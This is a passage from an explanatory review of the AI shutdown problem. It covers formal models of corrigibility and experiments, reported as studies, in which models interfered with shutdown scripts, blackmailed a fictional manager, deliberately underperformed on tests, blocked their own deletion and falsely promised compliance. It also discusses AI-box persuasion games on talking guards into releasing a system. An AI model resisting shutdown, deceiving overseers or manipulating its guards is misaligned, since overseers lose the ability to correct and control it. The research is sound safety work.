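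Designers can't solve this by keeping the machine permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If there are other sources, the robot may have a reason to disable the switch, learn about U elsewhere, and then decide whether to go ahead.

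The game also assumes that the human knows U, which is a strong assumption when the system may understand its work far better than its supervisor does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each side some information that the other lacks. Giving either side more information can then make the machine wait for the human more often or less often, even if both have the same goal.

### Making the machine indifferent to the button

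A different approach is to leave the machine's goal alone and remove its interest in the switch. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, describes a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would treat the guard and the detonator as two more things it has to control. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it has no reason to control them.

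Soares and colleagues turned this into a model. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. Their machine gets one score, N, for doing its normal work and another, S, for shutting down properly once someone presses a button. If S is too low relative to N, the machine scores higher by keeping people away from the button, but if S is too high, it scores higher by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

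To balance the scores automatically, Soares and colleagues use a variation on Armstrong's technique. After a press, the machine receives:

S + E[N if nobody presses] − E[S if somebody presses]

On average the two S terms cancel, which leaves the score the machine would have expected from carrying on with its work. It therefore expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that such a machine shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any of its normal score to make a press more or less likely.

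Soares and colleagues also found serious flaws. Suppose the machine is running a building site and writes the software for the cranes and diggers. It won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make them halt when someone presses the button, because the correction makes up for whatever it loses on S. The original computer would shut down, but the cranes and diggers would keep working. This matters a great deal for systems that write software or start copies of themselves. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, according to Soares and colleagues, but it gives the machine a reason to act as if it held false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

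The other flaw is that the correction gives the machine a reason to have the button pressed after bad outcomes. Suppose the machine scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected score without a press then rises to 10, and the correction gives the machine the same score after a press. So the machine builds the arm, as if pressing the button on tails could keep the coin from landing tails. If it can't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that people press the button.

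Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear once a system is acting in the world. A computer can save its state and cut the power, but a machine halfway through putting up a building might endanger people by stopping suddenly. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) addresses this risk in a stricter standard, under which an ideal system obeys a shutdown command, makes sure that people give one when continuing would do more harm than good, and can stop without causing harm.

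Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a machine cleverer than its makers may find a way round limits they thought were solid. This conflicts with the containment argument, under which operators rely on exactly such limits. The two positions are compatible as advice for today, because nobody has a proven way to remove the motive to resist, but they differ on which safeguard operators should rely on most.

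### What a machine learns from interruptions

Training could teach an AI to avoid being stopped. For example, a warehouse robot might get a reward for each delivery, but its supervisor halts it whenever it approaches the loading bay while lorries are moving. The robot may learn that it gets less reward by going to the loading bay, or that it gets more when the supervisor can't reach the stop button. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong looked for learning methods without this side effect. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns the same behaviour it would have learned without interruptions.

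MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) reports that some common methods are already safely interruptible. One is Q-learning, which rates each action by the best that could follow it, so a forced stop doesn't count against the actions that came before. A related method called Sarsa rates each action by what actually followed, and needs a small change. This is one of the more practical results in the field, since it applies to methods that engineers use. However, it covers only what a system learns from past interruptions. A system could instead work out from a description of its switch that a press would end its task, and the result doesn't rule out the system acting on that conclusion.

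### Thornley's theorems

Thornley, a philosopher, set out to prove which kinds of machine will not leave a shutdown button alone. The theorems start from a moment when the machine can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The first theorem assumes that the machine:

1. compares two options in the same way whatever else is on offer;
2. has consistent rankings, so that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C;
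3. thinks at least one step ahead;
4. prefers a better chance of an outcome that it prefers;
5. doesn't mind how probability is divided between outcomes that it ranks equally;
6. doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.

A machine that prefers its shutdown button to be pressed, or to stay unpressed, will reliably try to bring about the outcome it prefers, so only a machine with no preference either way is safe.

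The second theorem shows how rare that is. It keeps the first two assumptions and adds completeness, which means that for any two options the machine either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. For example, a machine that looks for facts might find between zero and five of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. Thornley shows that it can then lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the other pairings, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one run and so has a motive to interfere with the button.

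Thornley's third theorem concerns how much the machine would give up to influence whether the button is pressed. A useful machine must be patient enough to give up something now for more later, for example to pass up 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow. But then it will also pass up today's 50 facts to stop somebody from pressing the button before it can collect the 101. The more patient the machine is, the more it will give up to influence the button.

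Developers could try to avoid this problem by giving up the sixth assumption and training the machine to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. A machine can interfere with a button by blocking it, misleading the person who would press it, or making promises. Training against each method may teach the machine a list of specific dislikes instead of a general one. The dislike may also be too weak to hold when tampering offers an unusually large gain.

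Thorstad thinks this is too pessimistic. He gives the example of a dog that prefers eating something disgusting off the pavement to leaving it there, but prefers to drop it when told to. Thornley's first theorem concerns what a machine prefers when nobody has asked it to stop, and a request changes the situation in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on would be bad, as in the off-switch game, and a machine that cares about people's wishes will see a difference between ignoring a request and never having had one. Thorstad accepts Thornley's point that machines won't always do what people want, but thinks this falls far short of showing that one would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Whether it would depends on how much it cares about such requests, which no theorem can settle. In tests, some real models have interfered with their own shutdown, though clearer instructions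 usually stopped them.

Thornley's preferred solution is to give up completeness. The machine would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so it would have no reason to make its run longer or shorter. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents of roughly this kind in 2026. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button that made the game last longer. They learned to choose at random between a short game and a long one, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

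Thorstad points out that the agent picks between a longer and a shorter game at random, even if the longer one would bring in a thousand coins and the shorter one only two. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness, which compares an agent only with others that had a game of the same length, differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. An owner who wants the coins might well buy a different agent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine this approach with the off-switch game by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of the problem of assisting someone whose preferences the machine has to learn.

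### Giving the machine its own shutdown as a goal

If an AI's goals give it a reason to stay on, designers could instead make shutdown its goal. Goldstein and Robinson see this as a tripwire in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), because an AI that worked out how to escape control would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer develops the idea into a design in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026).

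Conitzer's system has shutdown as its primary goal and useful work as its fallback. It runs inside two nested sandboxes. The operators make the outer one as strong as they can, but deliberately keep the inner one weak and put an off switch just outside it. A system with dangerous abilities should be able to reach the switch and will press it, while one that can't reach it does its work.

For this to work, every ability that would worry the operators has to give the system a way to switch itself off. If they fear that it might gain free access to the internet, they can set up a website that shuts it down when it visits. If they fear manipulation, they can let it shut itself down by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating a real person. This would relieve the operators of two of their hardest duties, noticing trouble in time and bringing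 themselves to press the switch.

Conitzer discusses several problems with the proposal at length. A system might shut itself down in a needlessly destructive way, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry, that machines might manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this less serious than it looks. Training might also fail to give the system the intended goal. And a system could work well for years, so that a society came to depend on it, and then find a way to switch itself off.

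Conitzer also gives an informal proof that the scheme would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous system, mainly to show how much the proof has to assume. It assumes that for every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to reach the switch. It also assumes that developers test a system between those two levels before they build the dangerous one, that this system presses the switch at once, and that people then stop building stronger systems. The last assumption looks the weakest. The obvious response for a company whose expensive new product keeps switching itself off is to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and Conitzer expects that something would eventually go wrong if companies kept doing this.

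### From a motive to an attempt

These models all examine whether an AI would want to resist being switched off, and most assume that it could. In the off-switch game, a robot that decides to bypass the human always succeeds. In Thornley's first theorem, trying to prevent a press of the shutdown button makes a press less likely, but the theorem doesn't specify by how much. Containment aims to reduce that effect to zero. Thornley also leaves open whether people could ensure that tampering would require a machine to give up more than it would ever accept losing.

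Suppose the human in the earlier example errs half the time, so that waiting is worth 2 to the robot and acting is worth 4. Suppose also that an attempt to bypass the human succeeds only with probability q, and that the operators switch the robot off if it fails. The attempt is then worth 4q, so the robot makes it only if q is more than one half. Fairly good containment would therefore be enough to keep this robot waiting, even though it has a motive to resist.

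The deterrent disappears once the operators have decided to press the switch. If the robot thinks their decision is a mistake and still believes its plan is worth 4, it gains nothing by waiting and loses nothing if an attempt fails. Any chance of success above zero is then reason enough to try.

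## Experiments in which AI models are told they will be shut down

The theory leaves open whether real AI models have any motive to resist being switched off. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving a model a task, telling it that a shutdown is coming, and recording what it does. The rates of resistance reported in 2025 come from models that newer ones have since replaced. The dispute over how to explain those rates continues and has shaped the better experiments of 2026.

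### Palisade's maths problems

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model a few simple maths problems to solve in a sandbox. Partway through, the model received a notice that its computer was about to shut down. It could allow the shutdown and leave its task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and solve the remaining problems. OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, interfered in 79 of the first 100 runs.

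The researchers had not told o3 to allow the shutdown in those runs. When they added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. xAI's Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, with or without the instruction.

Some readers objected that the instructions contradicted each other, because a model that shuts down can't finish its problems. Schlatter and colleagues then tried four clearer wordings, all of which asked the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not finished. The strongest added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Interference became less common but did not stop. Given such an instruction, OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs.

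OpenAI trains its models to put the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, above the user's messages, yet its models interfered more often when the request to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. All the models tested also interfered substantially more when they were warned that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again". Schlatter and colleagues thought it likely that the models had recognised such an implausible warning as fiction, so the increase may not show self-preservation.

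Palisade later extended the test to thirteen models. According to Thorstad, the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) kept working past the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest wording cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate instead rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. That version put the instruction in the system prompt, which probably explains the difference.

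Thorstad finds little cause for alarm in the study. It used a single task in which nobody stood to be hurt, and most of the resistance that remained after a clear instruction to allow shutdown came from one of the thirteen models. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported a demonstration with a robot. In its simulated trials, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

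### The reply from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025, offers a more ordinary explanation. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight on to the next problem, knowing this would trigger the shutdown.

By this standard, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. The failures included runs in which it saved its work or tried to hand in its answers early, as well as runs in which it sabotaged the shutdown. When the researchers told it beforehand that a shutdown might come and that it should comply, compliance rose to 84%. When they also made clear that the shutdown took precedence over the maths, and that the model should keep asking for problems, compliance rose to 100%. It stayed at 100% even when they told Gemini that they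 would wipe it and that a newer model would replace it. The same wording also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs.

The researchers then went back to the unclarified instructions but announced the shutdown only after the model had handed in its answers, so that allowing it no longer conflicted with finishing the task. All three models complied every time, which would be unlikely if they had a strong drive to survive.

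Gemini's written reasoning also pointed to confusion. In a third of the failed runs in the original version, Gemini considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. It failed less often after an advance warning, but considered this possibility in 89% of those failures. Google DeepMind concluded that the test gives better evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

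A participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, repeated both experiments on o4-mini with 100 runs each. The model interfered in about 15% of runs with Palisade's wording and in none with DeepMind's.

Palisade's researchers said that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation", according to Live Science, and Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes their finding that removing the ambiguity "often does not eliminate" the resistance. Both sides' results can be right, because DeepMind found that Palisade's wordings worked less well than its own. But DeepMind arrived at its wording after reading what the model had written in failed runs. Operators who face a new situation will not have such runs to learn from, and the DeepMind researchers do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

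### Anthropic's fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies, according to The Decoder. In one scenario, the model read that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In a text-only version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the manager in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

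The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal and whether the model faced replacement. Either condition alone could lead to harmful behaviour. Many models chose blackmail when they faced replacement but had no conflict of goals. Models also leaked confidential documents when their goals conflicted with the company's plans, even though nothing threatened them. When neither condition was present, they mostly behaved safely. Rules such as an order not to use people's private affairs as leverage reduced the harmful behaviour but did not end it.

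These rates aren't estimates of what a model would do in an ordinary office. Anthropic's researchers said they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (Fortune, 2025) and that real deployments usually offer better options. A model that could object or write to someone else in the company might well have done so.

The study also recorded whether Claude Opus 4 took the scenario to be real. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it described the events as real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This suggests that tests can make models look safer than they are. However, whatever led the model to suspect a test in some runs may also have made it more careful. Researchers would have to control what the model believes to measure how much that belief affects its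 behavior.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", their label for findings that point towards a danger but have significant flaws. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use.

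### Why the old blackmail rates fell

Anthropic has since worked out much of what went wrong with Claude 4. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of that model's safety training consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. The training had not covered situations in which it was an agent with an email account. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on the text it was originally trained on, which includes a great deal of science fiction about disobedient machines, and continued the scenario as if it were one of those stories.

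Two experiments support this. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In the other, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories of AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although they had not aimed the stories at blackmail.

Training on near-copies of the test in which the AI simply declined to misbehave lowered the average rate of misbehavior on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude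 Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies can hide a problem without removing it.

A rate near zero on the old blackmail test is therefore weak evidence of how models behave in other situations. Newer models may also recognise the test without saying so. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic's method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text sometimes showed that a model had recognised a simulated blackmail test as a test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that models have improved on the original scenario, but they found other simulations in which current models misbehaved. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often undermined an experiment it had objected to and hid what it had done, while most of the other models never undermined it covertly.

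### Current models

Two studies from late 2026 test recent models on a much larger scale. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming work and noted the next response. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks, six versions of the request and ten positions in each task.

They also dealt with a problem that the earlier tests had ignored. An agent that meets the words "stop now" can't always tell whether they come from its operators or from a stranger who has slipped them into a file, and it is supposed to ignore the stranger. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the agents a way to check a digital signature on the request. With that check available, the models failed to comply in about 2% of tests overall. They failed most often on a set of command-line tasks, for which the results were:

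| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check available | Obeyed a fake request in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

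Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests to stop and none of the signed ones, so its apparent resistance was mostly or perhaps entirely caution about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. An agent that stops whenever anyone asks is easy to switch off but also easy to sabotage, and operators can avoid this trade-off only by giving it a way to recognise them. Grok 4.6 did far better than Grok 4 had in Palisade's test, although the tests are too different to compare directly.

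Agents occasionally failed to comply even after confirming that the request was genuine. On recordings of real developers at work, only 1.4% of responses failed to comply, but 61% of those failures came after a successful check. The agents often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had used 95% of its budget and was ordered to stop, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry.

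Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates with a different method. Their 142 scenarios give an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to report its own fault, accept a shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. The agents protected themselves in 26.4% of 6,944 runs across 15 models. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the runs where agents protected themselves, the step the person needed never happened.

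The gap between 2% and 26% comes at least partly from what the researchers counted. In *ShutdownMod*, the agent receives an order to stop. In *SurvAIval*, a simulated person describes a problem, leaves the decision to the agent and then stays silent. Even protesting before complying counts as self-preservation. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human, which Zhang and colleagues concede can be reasonable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior is harder to excuse, since it acted covertly in more than half of its cases and usually blocked the outcome. Across all the models, the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did in 35% of the self-preservation cases, so operators who read only the conversation would have thought it had obeyed.

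Agents sometimes protect other AI systems too. Fortune (2026) reported on experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models interfered with the shutdown of another model. The article contrasted these experiments with work by Google DeepMind, in which sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once the instructions stopped stressing the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Fortune that her team's instructions had not stressed the goal's importance.

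### Survival, habit or confusion

There are three main explanations for these results. The first is a drive to survive, a general tendency to keep running regardless of the task. The second is a habit of finishing tasks, which a model could acquire in training. Companies train reasoning models on many problems whose answers a program can check, and a model that stops early earns no reward. Palisade Research leaned towards this view in *Help keep AI under human control* (December 2025), saying that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. The third is confusion about which instruction takes priority or who gave it.

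The explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | Drive to survive | Habit of finishing | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the work is done | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| A clear, verified order comes in mid-task | Resists | May resist | Complies |
| Someone cancels the task but leaves the model running | Complies | May resist | Complies if the order is clear |
| Shutdown means deletion instead of a pause | Resists more | No change | No change |

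Confusion explains much of the resistance Palisade saw in 2025, since one clear paragraph was enough to end it in three models. It can't explain the agents in 2026 that verified an order and carried on anyway. Most of those cases seem to fit a habit of finishing tasks. In *ShutdownMod*, agents most readily obeyed a request saying that the task had been cancelled, which left them nothing to finish.

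A reader commenting on Schlatter and colleagues' post reported a test of the same idea. The reader rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule, under which the model earned points for solving the problems until a shutdown notice came, and after that only for allowing the shutdown. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never interfered and codex-mini did so once. Adding a line like the "never run again" warning led to interference in at most two runs out of 100. If these models had a drive to survive, it was weaker than their trained tendency to score well.

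*SurvAIval* provides the best evidence for something like a survival drive, using pairs of scenarios that differ only in the consequences of the agent's decision. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. Neither an unfinished task nor an unclear order easily explains that difference. In a larger set of scenarios, agents blocked permanent deletion in 24% of runs and restriction in 12%. The drop came entirely from cases in which they cited their own fate, while those in which they cited the task stayed at 12% of runs.

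Other pairs suggest motives besides survival. Agents resisted deleting their own memory in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. They broke the rules to save an ordinary software tool from a cost cut at least as often as to save themselves. So several motives seem to be involved, in proportions that differ between models. Some of the apparent survival drive may also be the storytelling that Kutasov and colleagues describe, in which the model plays a machine that fears deletion, though actions taken in that role would do the same damage.

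Survival and habit are also harder to separate than the table suggests. A model that resists shutdown only to finish its maths is doing what Omohundro predicted of his chess robot. When a commenter made this objection to Google DeepMind, one of the researchers replied that a motive tied to the present task is different from a general one built in by training, and that the experiment gave no evidence of the general kind. The difference matters to operators because a motive tied to a task ends with the task. But some tasks, such as keeping a company's network secure, have no end, so the motive could persist too.

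To separate the three explanations, an experiment would have to vary three conditions independently: whether the work is finished, whether shutdown means deletion or a pause, and whether the order is clear and verified. Researchers could insert the eight resulting combinations into recordings of real work to make the test harder to recognise. Existing studies cover parts of this design. Biyani and colleagues used verified orders but did not systematically vary what a shutdown meant for the model. Zhang and colleagues varied the model's fate but left the decision to the agent, which makes it hard to tell disobedience from poor judgement.

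### A switch within the model's reach

All these tests used weak means of stopping the model. Palisade's switch was a program the model could reach on the same computer. Anthropic's test relied on a manager whom the model could email and threaten with exposing a secret. *ShutdownMod* had no switch to defeat, because the researchers only asked the agent to stop and blocked any further commands. The rates are therefore evidence about motive, not about how well a cutoff outside the system's reach would work.

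The design of the switch affected the test results. In most of the *SurvAIval* scenarios, the agent had to carry out the unwelcome step itself. When the step would happen on schedule unless the agent blocked it, agents protested slightly more, but the share of runs in which they prevented it fell from 24% to 16%. Many agents would delay a step they had been told to carry out but would not act to block a scheduled one. This favours switches that work without the system's cooperation, such as the chip Nitzberg describes, which runs only while it keeps receiving permission.

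The tests could also miss the more worrying kind of resistance. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operators into never asking it to stop would score as perfectly compliant. They also gave their agents ordinary programming tasks, so the results provide little evidence of how a model that had acquired a harmful goal in training would behave. Schlatter and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the models available then posed no significant threat because they could not make and carry out long-term plans, a reassurance that would not apply to models that could.

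## Experiments on whether an AI could persuade the people guarding it

An AI system that controls no machinery can still act through the people who read its output. In most containment plans, at least one of those people can widen the system's permissions, plug in a cable or delay pressing the kill switch. If the system could persuade that person, the strength of the other safeguards would hardly matter. The evidence on whether it could comes from amateur role-plays that began in 2002 and from large controlled trials of AI persuasion published in 2026.

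### The AI-box games

In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky kept meeting people who thought a sealed AI would be safe because they would refuse to let it out. That March he offered one of them, Nathan Russell, a test. Yudkowsky would play the AI and Russell its gatekeeper, they would talk by text for at least two hours, and Russell would get $10 if he kept the AI in. Russell let it out, and so did David McFadzean, who played for $20 in July.

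Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules only after the second game. The person playing the AI may say anything inside the fiction but may not offer or threaten anything outside it. A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly, and the gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none. Some rules put the gatekeeper in a weaker position than a real guard. The gatekeeper decides alone, can't consult anyone or leave early, and must accept the AI player's account of the results of any test of the AI.

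People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, of which he won the first and lost the other two. He stopped because he disliked what losing did to him. His record as the AI is three wins in five games. Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. According to Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Yudkowsky and Corwin both won many games but not all.

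Later players have had mixed results. One who goes by Tuxedage won one game as the AI in 2013, but maintained in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that gatekeepers should win by default. Tuxedage then played two more games to find out whether the win had been skill or luck, and lost both. The fee was $300 per game and would have risen to $750 for a win. According to *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, the gatekeepers had put their chances of losing at 2% and under 1%, while Tuxedage had given himself a 90% chance of winning one game and 85% the other. Both gatekeepers said afterwards that they had come close to giving in.

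In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), a player called Datawitch describes giving in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake. Datawitch had at first thought the game wasn't worth playing because losing seemed impossible.

Hardly anyone can check how the winners did it. The rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree, and Yudkowsky has never published his transcripts. When somebody asked for them in July 2002, he replied that readers would only tell themselves that they would not have been convinced. He added, "I don't want anyone else to know the human root password." His first reason is fair, since an argument that fails on a reader might have worked on the person it was meant for. But without the transcripts, outsiders also can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in for reasons that would persuade a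 real guard. Commenters on Datawitch's account pointed out that a gatekeeper might accept a private bribe, or might want the public to take the danger more seriously. One suggested that a trusted third party could read the transcripts and rule out such explanations.

### What a handful of games can show

Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". By the usual statistical standard, three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, and that range assumes the players were a fair sample. They were not, because Yudkowsky accepted only people who wanted to box a superhuman AI and could not imagine being persuaded, at least until the money tempted him to relax this rule. Gatekeepers who win easily may also never write about it, as one who had won easily remarked to Datawitch.

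The games do refute one strong claim, if the players were honest. Some people who are certain that no words could move them are wrong, and it took only a human being and an evening to show it. How often a guard would give in is a different matter. A gatekeeper who types the losing phrase gives up a few dollars and has released nothing, and everybody in the game knows that. One commenter offered to bet up to $100,000 at ten to one against being talked into a release, and predicted that nobody would accept. Another compared the game to prisons, where inmates talk to guards every day and very rarely talk their way out. (A hospital worker answered that prisoners do escape, sometimes during medical visits, though those cases seem to have involved slipping away from an escort.)

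Using a human player, however, may understate the risk. If an ordinary person can sometimes persuade the guard in two hours, a more persuasive system with months to try might do better. In 2002 nobody could test whether an AI would be more persuasive than a person.

### AI against professional persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which AI models and people competed to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

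The researchers gave the human debaters a good deal of help. The debaters chose the proposals, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for a second round after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
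|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for it. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

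The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims it made mattered more than their accuracy, and participants were very poor at telling true claims from false ones.

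### Open and hidden persuasion

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to talk with somebody who might try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use. They built their own chatbot, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. The first used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The second used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

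Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a referendum on a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, and the 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason was that the chatbot often had no chance to make its argument. The researchers had chosen a topic with many openings and added features to create more, but 40% of the second group never saw the payment mentioned. Even those who did see the argument were persuaded far less than the people in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded than the rest. The second group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

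### From a donor to a guard

Releasing an AI system is a far larger request than giving away part of a £1 bonus. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, an impressive 48% supported it after talking to the AI, but about half still did not, even though they had nothing to lose by agreeing. A guard who releases an AI could lose a job and perhaps go to prison, and has already said no in advance.

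Guards also know they are dealing with an AI. That alone may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as written by AI has not made it less persuasive. Training might help more. Velez and colleagues cite 2026 work in which a short lesson about AI partly protected people from being politically persuaded by it.

The operators' greatest advantage is probably that they set the rules of the conversation. They can limit how much the system writes and how fast, which made the AI in the British trials only as persuasive as a good debater. They can also end any conversation in which the system raises its own release, leaving it only hidden persuasion, which had little effect in the American trial. This protection has limits, because Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot, and a guard whose job is to discuss the system's work gives it many more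 openings than somebody planning a holiday does.

Other differences favour the system. The trials measured averages, but a system trying to get out needs to persuade only the most persuadable guard. It may not have to ask for its release if it can persuade a guard to approve an extra tool or dismiss an alarm as a fault. A commenter on Datawitch's account made a related point about AI companies, whose staff read a new model's test answers and then decide whether to let it interact with the public. Relying on those answers is risky if people can't tell the model's true claims from its false ones.

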